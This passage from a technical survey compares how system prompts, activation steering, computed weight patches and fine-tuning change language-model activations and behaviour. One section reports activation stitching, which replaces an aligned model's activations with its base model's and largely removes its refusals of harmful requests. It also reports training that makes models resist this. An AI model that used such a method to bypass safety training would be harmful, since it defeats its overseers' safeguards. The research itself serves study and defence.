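| 2 | two | zero | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | two | two | 0 | zero |
| 4 | two | five | five | five |
| 5 | two | four | four | four |
| 6 | two | two | two | 10 |
| 7 | two | one | three | one |

Adding one vector made the model give a number instead of a city, but the number was always two. The more complex maps made the answer depend on the photograph. Adding a vector worked better when the original question was "Are there people in this image?", matching the real activation's answer in four of the seven cases, probably because the model had already gathered some information about the people at that token. These are only a few printed examples, but they show that a vector can switch the type of answer without supplying its content.

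The maps depended little on the exact wording of the second question and more on the texts. In Llama-3-8B, maps fitted to a rephrased question about emotion explained almost as much as maps fitted to the original, except in the earliest layers. But when Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted the maps on the emotional stories and applied them to passages in different writing styles, translation explained much less in the deeper layers.

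### How far a single direction suffices

A single direction can closely imitate a sycophancy prompt, while a change of question needs an affine map. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments compare different things. Heyman and Vandeputte compare the tokens within a reply, while Cheng and Kriegeskorte compare many stories or images at one token, the last of the input. The translation Cheng and Kriegeskorte find therefore doesn't show whether the push stays constant while the model writes. A prompt could shift the last input token by almost the same vector for every story and still affect the reply unevenly.

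The methods are also more similar than they look. Wherever PSR adds anything, its formula with α = 1 becomes *h* + (*w* · *h* + *b*)*z*, which is a very restricted affine map. The change it makes is always along *z*, and its size depends only on the activation's component along *w*. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, this map has 8,193 trained numbers, while the matrix *M* of a general affine map has about 16.8 million.

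A single direction works well when the prompt asks for more or less of something, such as flattery, and the rest of the reply can stay much the same. It can also switch the type of task, as function vectors do for one-line instructions. A single direction is not enough for some of the format rules, or when the model has to bring forward different information about each input. Many cases lie between one direction and a full affine map, and neither experiment shows how many directions a typical system prompt needs. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest testing versions of PSR that use a few directions instead of one.

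Moving activations in a straight line can also be the wrong way to get from one behaviour to another. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment that gradually moved a model's activations from one answer towards another on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Along a straight line, the probability jumped between non-consecutive days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Along a curve fitted to the model's own activations, the probability moved through the days in order.

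### Prompting compared with activation steering

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost never produces an activation that any prompt could produce. The vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite, so a model has only finitely many possible prompts. The activations these prompts produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered activation has zero probability of landing exactly on one of them. The proof covers random steering vectors and vectors computed as a difference of averages, such as persona vectors. Even if someone chooses a vector that makes the steered activation match a prompt's activation exactly at one token, the two activations almost surely differ at the next.

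Mishra and colleagues conclude that a successful steering attack doesn't show that users could get the same result with a prompt. This caution is sensible, but the theorem concerns only exact equality. It applies even to a random vector too small to change a single word of the output, so it doesn't show that steering and prompting differ in any way that affects behaviour. The relative errors that Heyman and Vandeputte measured are more informative on this point.

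Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) measured the difference another way in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Normally, about 50 features were active per token. Adding a constant vector meant to reduce sycophancy raised this to over 150, so the steered activations looked unlike ordinary ones.

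Saini and colleagues also searched for prompts that move the last token's activation away from sycophancy. With one of their two methods, the number of active features stayed between 50 and 60. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic answer fell from 72.5% to 49.8%. A handwritten instruction lowered it to 70.5%, and the constant vector lowered it to 54.5%. Searching along a random direction gave 74.1%, so the choice of direction mattered.

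These scores don't show that the model became more honest. The questions offered two answers, so random guessing would also give 50%. Many of the prompts were gibberish, and some contained the letter of the non-sycophantic option, which the model may have copied.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a common account of the two methods. They treat the model as estimating how likely it is that a concept, such as a certain persona, applies to the current text. If *c* is the concept, *c*′ its absence and *x* the context, then

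log [p(*c*|*x*) / p(*c*′|*x*)] = log [p(*c*) / p(*c*′)] + log [p(*x*|*c*) / p(*x*|*c*′)]

The first term on the right is the model's starting assumption, which steering changes. The second is the evidence from the context, which grows as the prompt gives more examples. Because the terms add up, two weak interventions can have a strong effect together. With a starting probability of 1%, the logarithm of the odds is −4.6. Adding 3 through either steering or examples raises the probability to 17%, but adding 3 through each raises it to 80%.

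The account predicted Llama-3.1-8B's answers with a correlation of 0.98 at steering strengths not used to fit it. Bigelow and colleagues used up to 128 examples of a persona's answers as context, so an instruction in a system prompt might behave differently. But Heyman and Vandeputte's format tests also showed that the two methods can reinforce each other. On Gemma-2-9B, the instruction alone achieved 85.7%, and adding PSR at one layer raised this to 93.1%.

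### A concept that the model represents but does not write about

A prompt can also change the activations with little or no effect on the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. In a control condition, Lindsey told them not to think about aquariums. The models wrote the same sentence in both conditions, so differences in output could not explain differences in activations. Lindsey measured the cosine similarity between the activations and a vector for the concept of aquariums.

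In Claude Opus 4.1, about two thirds of the way through the layers, the similarity was higher when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. When it was told not to, the similarity was still slightly above the level for unrelated words. Every Claude model in the study showed this difference on average. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to telling the model to do so. Mentioning the word in a positive or negative statement, such as "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums", made much less difference or none.

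As with the sycophancy prompts, the shift was concentrated on certain tokens, although Lindsey found no obvious pattern in which ones. In the older Claude 3 models, some of the shift remained in the final layer. Opus 4.1 also showed a clear shift, but its later layers cancelled it before it could reach the output.

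## A prompt rewritten as a change of weights: the Mars weather forecast

A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but researchers can write its effect as a change of weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved that, at any given token, a transformer without the prompt gives the same output as one with it if someone first adds the right matrix to some of its weights. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extended the proof to the architectures of current language models and tested it on a weather forecast for Mars. Prompting therefore looks like temporary fine-tuning, though how similar the two are depends on what the matrix represents and how long it stays valid.

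### Deriving the patch

Take one block of a transformer, which is an attention layer followed by an MLP. At some token, let *a* be the attention layer's output without the prompt and *a*<sub>C</sub> its output with the prompt. The MLP first multiplies this vector by a weight matrix *W*, and everything it does afterwards depends only on the result. To get the prompted output without the prompt, we therefore need a matrix *M* such that

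(*W* + *M*)*a* = *W**a*<sub>C</sub>

Subtracting *W**a* from both sides gives

*M**a* = *W*(*a*<sub>C</sub> − *a*)

Many matrices satisfy this. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

*M* = *W*(*a*<sub>C</sub> − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

The formula works because *a*ᵀ*a* equals ‖*a*‖², so multiplying *M* by *a* gives *W*(*a*<sub>C</sub> − *a*). Any other solution is *M* plus a matrix *N* with *Na* = 0. The rows of *N* are perpendicular to *a* and the rows of *M* are multiples of *a*, so adding *N* increases the sum of squares. The formula fails only if *a* is zero.

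*M* is a rank-1 matrix, the product of a column and a row. Multiplying any vector by *M* gives a multiple of *W*(*a*<sub>C</sub> − *a*), and the size of that multiple depends only on the vector's component along *a*.

Suppose *W* has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the prompt changes the attention output at one token from (2, 0) to (2, 1). The difference is (0, 1), and *W* turns it into the column (2, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (2, 0) and dividing by 4 gives a patch with the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). The table shows the result of applying the same patch to a second token, where the prompt changes the attention output from (0, 2) to (1, 2).

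| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output without the prompt, *a* | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Attention output with the prompt, *a*<sub>C</sub> | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Original weights without the prompt, *W**a* | (2, 0) | (4, 2) |
| Original weights with the prompt, *W**a*<sub>C</sub> | (4, 1) | (5, 2) |
| First token's patch without the prompt, (*W* + *M*)*a* | (4, 1) | (4, 2) |

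The patch reproduces the prompt's effect exactly at the first token but does nothing at the second, because (0, 2) is perpendicular to (2, 0).

A real block also adds the attention output directly to the residual stream, bypassing the MLP. Dherin and colleagues account for this by adding *a*<sub>C</sub> − *a* to the MLP's final bias, a constant vector that the MLP adds to its output. At that token, this is the same as adding a steering vector. To cover a whole model, they patch the blocks in order, so that each block receives the same input at the current token as it does in the prompted run. In a 10-layer transformer, the patched and prompted runs differed by about 0.000001. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, independently extended the proof to later blocks with the usual layer normalisation and to every token position,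 each of which has its own rank-1 update.

### Reproducing the forecast

The blocks of Gemma 3 differ from the simple case in several ways. The MLP normalises its input and multiplies it by two matrices instead of one. It has no final bias. Instead, it normalises its output and multiplies each coordinate by a trained scale. Goldwaser and colleagues give both input matrices a rank-1 patch, with the normalised vectors in place of *a* and *a*<sub>C</sub>. The scale then has to supply the part that bypasses the MLP, so they change it in each coordinate by

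change in scale = (*a*<sub>C</sub> − *a*) / (MLP output before scaling)

They also prove a general version, which covers Llama, Qwen, Mistral and most other common designs. It requires the model to have parameters that can correct the MLP's input and others that can correct its output.

For the main test, they gave the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 the prompt "Write a single-sentence weather forecast for Mars", to be written from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. For each token of the reply, they did the following:

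1. Run the original model on the prompt and the reply so far, and record the output of every block.
2. Give a second copy of the model only the latest token. Patch its first block so that the output matches the recorded one, pass that output to the second block, and continue to the last.
3. Compare the logits that the two models give for the next token.
4. Compute new patches for the next token.

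The patched weights therefore replace both the prompt and all the earlier words of the reply. When the two models predicted different tokens, the researchers recorded a mismatch and continued with the original model's token, so that one error could not affect the rest of the sentence.

With 32-bit numbers, the logits were almost identical and the two models chose the same token every time. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in practice, they agreed on only 87.5% of tokens. The disagreement came from the division in the formula for the scale, which magnifies rounding errors when the MLP's output is small. Suppose the patch has to add 0.5 to a coordinate where the MLP's output is 0.001. The scale must rise by 500. If rounding turns the 0.001 into 0.0012, the patch adds 0.6 instead of 0.5. Making most of the correction in the MLP's output matrix, and leaving only a small remainder for the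 scale, brought agreement back to 100%. Falcon-7B, which doesn't normalise the MLP's output and so avoids the division, matched on every token even in bfloat16.

The close match confirms the algebra and shows that rounding errors are manageable. The match was almost guaranteed, because the procedure copies its targets from a run with the prompt. The procedure works equally well when the model fails to follow the prompt. Another test prompt was a request for exactly 20 words on the meaning of life without the letter "e", and neither the original model nor the patched model followed the restriction.

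### What the equivalence explains

Dherin and colleagues point out that the proof holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a model has before training. An untrained model produces gibberish, and a patch would reproduce the prompt's effect on that gibberish. So the existence of a patch can't explain why a trained model follows an instruction.

The model does not compute the patch either, which is why Dherin and colleagues call the update "implicit". The prompted model performs its ordinary computation, and the patched model gets the same result from a different one. To find *M*, a researcher needs *a*<sub>C</sub>, which comes from running the model with the prompt. The patch contains no information beyond *W* and the two attention outputs, so researchers cannot use it to predict what an untried system prompt will do.

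The patch's location is also partly the researcher's choice. Infinitely many weight changes would give the same output, and in theory changing the last block alone could reproduce the whole prompt's effect, although Goldwaser and colleagues found this numerically unreliable. Some models, such as GPT-J, run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP never receives that block's attention output. The proof still assigns the prompt's effect in such a block to the MLP's weights, so a patch in the MLP is not evidence that the prompt acts there.

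These patches differ from fine-tuning mainly in how long they last. Each patch is exact only for one token after one particular history, while fine-tuned weights stay the same for every token of every conversation. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore present their method as a way to describe what context does, not as a more efficient way to run a model.

The equivalence connects two techniques that researchers had developed separately. The correction for the direct path has the form of a steering vector, and the correction to the input matrix has the form of the rank-1 edits that researchers use to change a fact stored in a model. Dherin and colleagues suggest that both techniques act on the mechanism a model uses to adapt to its context. Their suggestion goes further than the proof, which shows only that a vector and a rank-1 matrix are enough to reproduce the context's effect at one token.

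### A comparison with fine-tuning

Dherin and colleagues also asked whether the patches resemble the changes training would make. When the context grows one token at a time, the patch changes at each step, and they write each change as a step of gradient descent, the standard training method. But they acknowledge that any sequence of changes can be written this way, by defining a loss at each step whose gradient equals the change.

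The patch equals one real step of gradient descent on the squared error if attention has no softmax, the weights have certain hand-picked values, and the prompt consists of numerical examples. This proves that a transformer can learn from its prompt in this way, but it doesn't prove that trained language models do.

Their experiment used linear regression. The researchers first trained a small transformer on prompts built from many linear functions. Each prompt gave several inputs with their outputs under one unknown function, then a new input whose output the model had to predict. The researchers then computed the patch for the first few examples and separately fine-tuned the MLP's weights on the same examples. As the number of examples grew, the error on new inputs fell similarly with both methods, and the two weight changes pointed in similar directions.

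The identity would hold even if the two changes were unrelated, so their similar directions are evidence of something more. But this model had learned only to do regression from examples. A request for a Mars forecast contains no examples with correct answers, so there is no obvious fine-tuning run to compare it with.

The theorem also applies if a recurrent network, an older way of processing sequences, replaces attention. In the same regression setting, the patches from attention changed less and less as examples accumulated, while those from the recurrent network kept fluctuating. Dherin and colleagues offer this as a reason why recurrent networks are worse at learning from a prompt. If so, the difference in learning comes from how the patches change as examples accumulate, since both architectures produce them.

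### One patch for every token

A reusable patch would let a developer drop the prompt and keep its effect. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as making the updated model's answers without the prompt as close as possible to the original model's answers with it. Developers usually do this by training, but the formula for *M* suggests a method that needs no gradient descent.

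In the worked example, a single matrix can reproduce the prompt's effect at both tokens. Adding a patch with the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) to *W* gives the required outputs, (4, 1) at the first token and (5, 2) at the second. But the same patch also determines the output at every other token. Suppose the prompt changes the attention output at a third token from (2, 2) to (2, 3). The prompted model computes (8, 3), but the patched one computes (9, 3). With more tokens than coordinates, one matrix usually can't match the prompted model at every token and can only keep the total error small.

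Dherin and colleagues call such a compromise a thought patch. They tested it on a one-block transformer for linear regression, fitting the patch to between 1 and 100 inputs. A patch fitted to few inputs worked for those inputs but not for new ones. With more inputs, this gap narrowed, and the patch came close to the accuracy of the full prompt.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, applied the idea to Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters. Their patch has two parts, which they calculate from the attention outputs at many tokens *i*:

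thought vector = average of (*a*<sub>C,i</sub> − *a*<sub>i</sub>)

thought matrix = [Σ *W*(*a*<sub>C,i</sub> − *a*<sub>i</sub>)*a*<sub>i</sub>ᵀ] × [Σ *a*<sub>i</sub>*a*<sub>i</sub>ᵀ]⁻¹

The thought vector is an ordinary steering vector, while the thought matrix makes the change depend on the input, as the affine maps between two questions did. Mazzawi and colleagues needed only five or ten examples for most tasks. They then ran the patched model without the instruction.

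| Task | Original model with instruction | Patched model without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Multiply three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a French word | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate a Spanish word | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

The translation scores measure similarity of meaning, not exact matches. The arithmetic scores are the best of ten steps on 20 test questions, so they are slightly inflated. On a style task that involved rewriting toxic comments politely, the patch left 6.2% of the outputs toxic, compared with 6.7% for the instruction. However, the patch's rewrites were less faithful, scoring 62.2 for similarity to human-approved versions, compared with 68.1 for the instruction.

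The patches depend heavily on wording. When Mazzawi and colleagues used one to store a made-up dictionary of 32 entries, the model gave the right value 91% of the time for questions phrased like those used to compute the patch. Accuracy fell to 42.7% for new phrasings. A handful of short examples can't determine a matrix that acts on more than a thousand coordinates, so many matrices fit the examples but differ on other inputs.

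*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) reports worse results from an independent test, which tried a single fixed rank-1 update based on the formula of Dherin and colleagues on six tasks with Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model averaged 89.3% with 16 examples in the prompt, but only 12.8% with the fixed update and no examples. Scores with the update ranged from 58.8% on capitals to zero on French translation and arithmetic. Skianis and Likas caution that a better implementation might do more, since they tuned only the update's layer and strength.

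Skianis and Likas trained a rank-1 update to one MLP matrix by gradient descent on the same 16 examples, and it reached 88.2%. Being rank 1 is therefore not what limits these patches, since a suitable fixed matrix existed that the formula did not produce.

They also had other AI models, including Claude Fable 5.1, edit the weights directly without gradient descent. In one experiment, these models tried to make a larger Qwen model reason through mathematical word problems without being asked to think step by step. The edited models solved 59.1% of the problems, while the unedited model solved 40.8% without the request in its prompt and 59.0% with it. One edit, a rank-1 change to a single matrix, shifted the residual stream in almost the same direction as the request did (cosine similarity 0.95). A small permanent change of weights can therefore closely imitate a simple instruction like this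 one.

On the six original tasks, Fable 5.1's edits averaged 88.5% accuracy. Many of them added a task vector whenever the text had the expected "Input:" and "Output:" layout. When the researchers rephrased the same tasks as questions and answers, the edits' accuracy fell to 13%, compared with 48% for the trained rank-1 update and 89% with the examples in the prompt. The prompt's advantage fits the derivation, in which attention computes a new *a*<sub>C</sub> for every token, whatever the wording, while a fixed patch is limited by the cases used to make it.

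A patch can also supplement a prompt. *PatchKV* (2026) compresses the stored keys and values of a long context to save memory, then fits a patch to the MLP weights to make up for some of the lost information.

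## Models prompted and fine-tuned into the same specialists: what training changes that a prompt does not

The weight patches in the Mars experiment were calculated from a prompt, so we can learn little from them about what ordinary training does to a model. A fairer comparison is to give one model the same goal once with a system prompt and once by fine-tuning. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, did this for six kinds of specialist. They mainly wanted to know whether a specialist model predicts activity in the matching part of the human brain, but they also measured how far each method moved the model's activations.

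### Six specialists made in two ways

The researchers turned each of three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, into specialists in sensory experience, space, numbers, reasoning, social life and abstract ideas. The prompted specialists got a short system prompt. The spatial prompt began "You are an expert in spatial and visual processing" and told the model to focus on things like locations and distances. The fine-tuned specialists got no system prompt. For these, the researchers trained a LoRA correction on about 15,000 to 55,000 examples from each field.

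Both methods made the model more specialised. Fine-tuning lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, by an average of 22% to 40% on text from the specialist's field. When continuing neutral story openings, the prompted specialists used 1.9 to 3.7 more words from their field's vocabulary per 100 words than the original model did, not counting words that appeared in the prompts. Because these are different tests, they don't show whether a prompted specialist was as specialised as its fine-tuned counterpart.

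To measure how far apart the six specialists were, Sourati and colleagues gave them the same passages and compared their activations with CKA, the similarity score that Usama and Chang used to count changed layers:

separation = 1 − (average CKA over all pairs of specialists)

The separation between the fine-tuned specialists was 1.4 to 6.8 times that between the prompted ones, depending on the model and the passages. Separation here is 1 minus the average CKA, so averages of 0.90 for the fine-tuned specialists and 0.98 for the prompted ones would give separations of 0.10 and 0.02, a ratio of 5. The fine-tuned specialists were further apart in deeper layers, while the prompted ones stayed close together at every layer.

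This measure probably understates the prompts' effect. It uses one activation per passage, taken at the last token before the reply, and CKA does not measure the shared shift that Cheng and Kriegeskorte found to be large at that position. Fine-tuning can also add a shared shift, so the true ratio could be higher or lower. The ratio must also depend on how much training the specialists get.

Sourati and colleagues compared the two methods on 45 properties. Separation was the only property on which the same method came out ahead in all six combinations of model and story dataset. With 45 properties, one or two would show this consistency by chance, so the size of the gap is better evidence than its consistency.

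### Greater distance without a better match to the brain

For the brain comparison, the researchers used recordings from 62 people who had listened to stories or read sentences in a scanner. They fitted a linear map from each specialist's activations to the recorded activity. For each of six brain regions, they ranked the specialists by how much better they predicted activity inside the region than outside it. The score for a family of specialists was 3.5 minus the average rank of the matching specialists, so chance was 0 and a perfect match was 2.5.

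The score was positive in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and statistically significant in 12. Neither method was consistently better. Prompting produced a spatial specialist that matched its region well (0.86, compared with 0.00 for fine-tuning), but fine-tuning did better with numbers (1.39, compared with 0.96 for prompting).

In fine-tuned families whose six specialists differed more in where they predicted brain activity well, the specialists tended to match their own regions less well (correlation −0.55). As a control, the researchers fine-tuned models on text with superficial changes, such as reversed words or pirate English. These models differed from each other nearly four times as much as the specialists did in how well they predicted each region, but their differences did not correspond to the brain regions.

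When the researchers scored the prompted Llama specialists only on moments that concerned the region's field, the match did not improve. They conclude that the prompt changed how the model represented the whole story, including passages unrelated to the specialist's field. Since a prompt did about as well as training, they also suggest that specialisation mostly amplifies structure the model already has.

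### Instruction tuning reuses the heads that read the context

One might expect instruction tuning to change more, because it makes a model follow system prompts reliably. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instruction tuning gives a model new attention heads for using its context or adjusts the heads it already has. The study compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B on prompts that contradict what the model knows, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". A model can continue with "basketball", from the context, or with the true answer, from its weights.

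The researchers also wrote a longer version of each false claim, with invented supporting evidence. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer.

| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Longer passage, base | Longer passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

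Tuning made the models much more likely to reject a bare false statement, but it offered little protection against a well-written false passage.

To find the heads responsible, Pandere and colleagues estimated how much a small change in each head's output would push the model from one answer towards the other. They then compared the most important heads before and after tuning, using the Jaccard index:

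overlap = (heads on both lists) / (heads on at least one list)

Overlap is the number of heads that two lists share divided by the number of different heads across both, so two lists of ten that share eight score 8/12, or 0.67. The overlap was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma, whereas 95% of random pairs of lists would score about 0.05 or less. Connections between components overlapped less, at 0.39 to 0.61. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning "gates" the existing heads, changing their influence without replacing them.

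They also silenced the five heads that most favoured the context, by replacing each head's output with its average. This lowered the rate of false answers by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models and by 10 to 34 points in the tuned ones. As a share of each model's starting rate, which was lower in the tuned models, the drop was 46% to 95% before tuning and 38% to 92% after. Silencing random heads from the same half of the model changed the rate by 3 points or less on average.

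The same heads matter in both versions, but it is less clear what tuning changed. The researchers also scored each head from −1 (favours the model's memory) to 1 (favours the context), and tuning changed these scores by less than 0.05 on average. That is small next to the drop of 41 to 50 points in false answers. Some of that drop may come from parts of the model the researchers examined less closely, such as the MLPs.

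The prompts contained facts, not instructions, and had no chat format or system message, so the result does not show which heads give a system prompt priority. But it fits the earlier finding that instruction vectors from tuned models can work in base models, since both suggest that much of the mechanism exists before instruction tuning.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, found that the effect of tuning depends on the input. For each text in a large set, they listed the ten others with the most similar activations at a given layer, then compared these lists between models. On ordinary web text, the lists from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B agreed well at all corresponding layers. On prompts from a test of instruction following, they agreed much less in the later layers. This result comes from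 only one pair of models, but it suggests that instruction tuning can leave a model's handling of ordinary text largely unchanged.

### Persona directions that predate fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to monitor fine-tuning, by measuring how far training moves a model's activations along each vector. Researchers can therefore use the same vector to measure the effects of both prompting and training.

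In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of these directions in OLMo-3-7B. The model's developers had published versions saved during pretraining, the first phase of training on general text. Because a base model doesn't reliably follow a system prompt such as "be evil", the researchers described a character called Alex, who wants to cause harm, and had the model continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet.

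Researchers could extract working persona vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model could not write coherently enough for the method to work, so the directions may have existed even earlier. Adding these early vectors to the final instruction-tuned model still made it more evil, sycophantic or impolite. A vector for humour developed much later.

The directions changed during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so about 9% of their squared length lay along the final direction. That overlap is enough to steer with, although the early vectors only roughly match the final ones.

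Later training mostly changed how strongly steering worked. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors weakened after the next stage, which trained the model to prefer some answers to others. A final stage of reinforcement learning changed little. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the personas and later training adjusts their "volume". They found broadly similar results in a second model, Apertus-8B.

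### Traces of training on unrelated text

Changing the weights can also alter a model's activations when nothing in the input calls for it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that other researchers and they themselves had fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference at each position *j*, in a middle layer:

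δ<sub>j</sub> = average of [*h*<sub>j</sub>(fine-tuned) − *h*<sub>j</sub>(original)]

This is the same subtraction as for the prompt-induced shift, but with two sets of weights instead of two inputs. To interpret the result, δ, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat words, and recorded the output. For a model that had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also used δ as a steering vector. When they asked the model trained on financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

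An AI agent that had these results and could send each model five prompts identified at least the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. Without the results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

These traces appear at the start of random web text, where there is no instruction, so they don't depend on attention to one.

To test whether the trace affects what the model predicts, Minder and colleagues removed it from the fine-tuned activations:

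*h*(new) = *h*(fine-tuned) − [(*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original)) · δ / ‖δ‖²] δ

This restores the activation's original value along δ and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. The models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well. Two of the three models tested this way also predicted ordinary web text better. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting, because the model can improve its predictions by always representing the subject that all the training examples share.

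Ordinary chat tuning left few traces or none, so the traces are typical of narrow training, not of fine-tuning in general. Adding an equal amount of web text to the narrow training data weakened the traces so much that the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject of the training, although even a small amount of web text also made one model learn the false facts less well.

### Returning a tuned model to its earlier behaviour

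A developer can undo a system prompt by deleting it. A fine-tuned model has no text to remove, but Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, found that supplying activations from the model's earlier version can often bring back the earlier behaviour. Their method, activation stitching, works as follows:

1. Run the original model on the input up to layer *l*.
2. Replace the fine-tuned model's activations at layer *l* with these, at every token.
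3. Let the remaining fine-tuned layers continue from there.
4. Repeat for each new token of the answer.

This is equivalent to joining the original model's first *l* layers to the fine-tuned model's remaining layers. When *l* is close to the last layer, the combination is almost the original model, so a return to the original behaviour means little. The same result is more informative when many fine-tuned layers still follow.

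Sharma and Trivedi tested six pairs of base and aligned models on 100 harmful requests, replacing the aligned model's activations with the base model's at different depths. In Mistral-7B, replacing them 31% of the way through the layers moved the refusal rate halfway back to the base model's level, and deeper replacements reduced it almost to zero. Two Qwen models reached the halfway point at 58% and 75% of the depth, and a version of Tülu 3 reached it at 88%. In five of the six models the answers mostly stayed coherent, so the later layers could work with the base model's activations but did not restore the refusals.

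The method's effect depends on more than the size of the change. In Llama-2-7B, random noise as large as the difference between the two models left the refusal rate at 98%, while stitching at the same layer reduced it to 28%. Adding the average difference as a steering vector left the rate at 94%. A constant vector can reveal the subject of narrow training, but undoing this model's safety training required the base model's own activations for the same prompt. This result is less certain than Mistral's because about half of Llama's stitched answers were incoherent from around that layer onwards.

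Stitching can also partly repair a model. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice sometimes makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, replacing the activations at layer 19 lowered the share of misaligned answers from 35.6% to 13.5%, and replacing them at layer 20 lowered it to 5.0%. The model still gave worse medical advice than the original.

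Developers can train against this kind of reversal. Before such training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.8% of harmful requests under stitching. Ordinary training on refusals raised this to 60.6%, and training the model to recover while stitched raised it to 95.4%.

### Trained habits that resist a system prompt

A system prompt acts on a model that training has already shaped, and the two sometimes conflict. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, told models to answer school mathematics problems like a student who is bad at mathematics. Qwen-2.5-14B still got 91% right, compared with 92.5% when told to answer like a good one.

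The researchers attribute this behavior to training for helpfulness. They tested only instruction-tuned models, so they could not check whether base models would play the weak student better. Not every model they tested behaved this way. Olmo-3.1-32B got only 19% right as the weak student.

Their remedy, a form of contrastive decoding, leaves both the weights and the activations alone. At each step, the model computes its logits twice, once with the custom system prompt and once with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant". The method then exaggerates the difference:

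*z*(new) = *z*(custom) + α × [*z*(custom) − *z*(default)]

Suppose the right answer gets a logit of 5 with the weak-student prompt and 8 with the default prompt, while a wrong answer gets 4 and 2. With α = 0, which is ordinary decoding, the right answer wins by 5 to 4. With α = 1, the right answer's logit becomes 5 + (5 − 8) = 2 and the wrong answer's becomes 4 + (4 − 2) = 6, so the wrong answer wins. The prompt had already moved the model towards the wrong answer, but not far enough to change its answer under ordinary decoding.

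The table shows Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy in both roles.

| Strength α | Playing a good student | Playing a weak student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.5% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 75.5% | 11.0% |

At α = 1, the good student hardly got worse, so the weak student's errors came mostly from the role. At α = 2, some of the loss looks like general damage.

In another test, Dong and colleagues gave the models a narrow job, such as medical assistant, and told them to refuse everything else. With α = 1, Llama-3.1-8B refused 60.6% of ordinary off-topic questions instead of 17.9%. But its acceptance of questions within its job also fell, from 98.9% to 72.5%, and to 43.9% at α = 2. Acceptance fell in the other four models too. These drops contradict the paper's claim that the models continued to accept legitimate questions.

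Strengthening a prompt therefore doesn't always make the model follow it better, because the method also exaggerates the prompt's unwanted side effects. *SyRuP* (2026) combines the same kind of contrast with a trained scorer that rates how well each candidate token fits the system prompt.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

Prompt distillation has the same goal as the thought patches, but reaches it by training a copy of the model to imitate the prompted original. According to the survey *Efficient Prompting Methods for Large Language Models* (2024), early work did this with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers. For a system prompt *s* and user message *x*, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions:

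loss = KL( *p*(answer | *s*, *x*; original weights) ‖ *p*(answer | *x*; new weights) )

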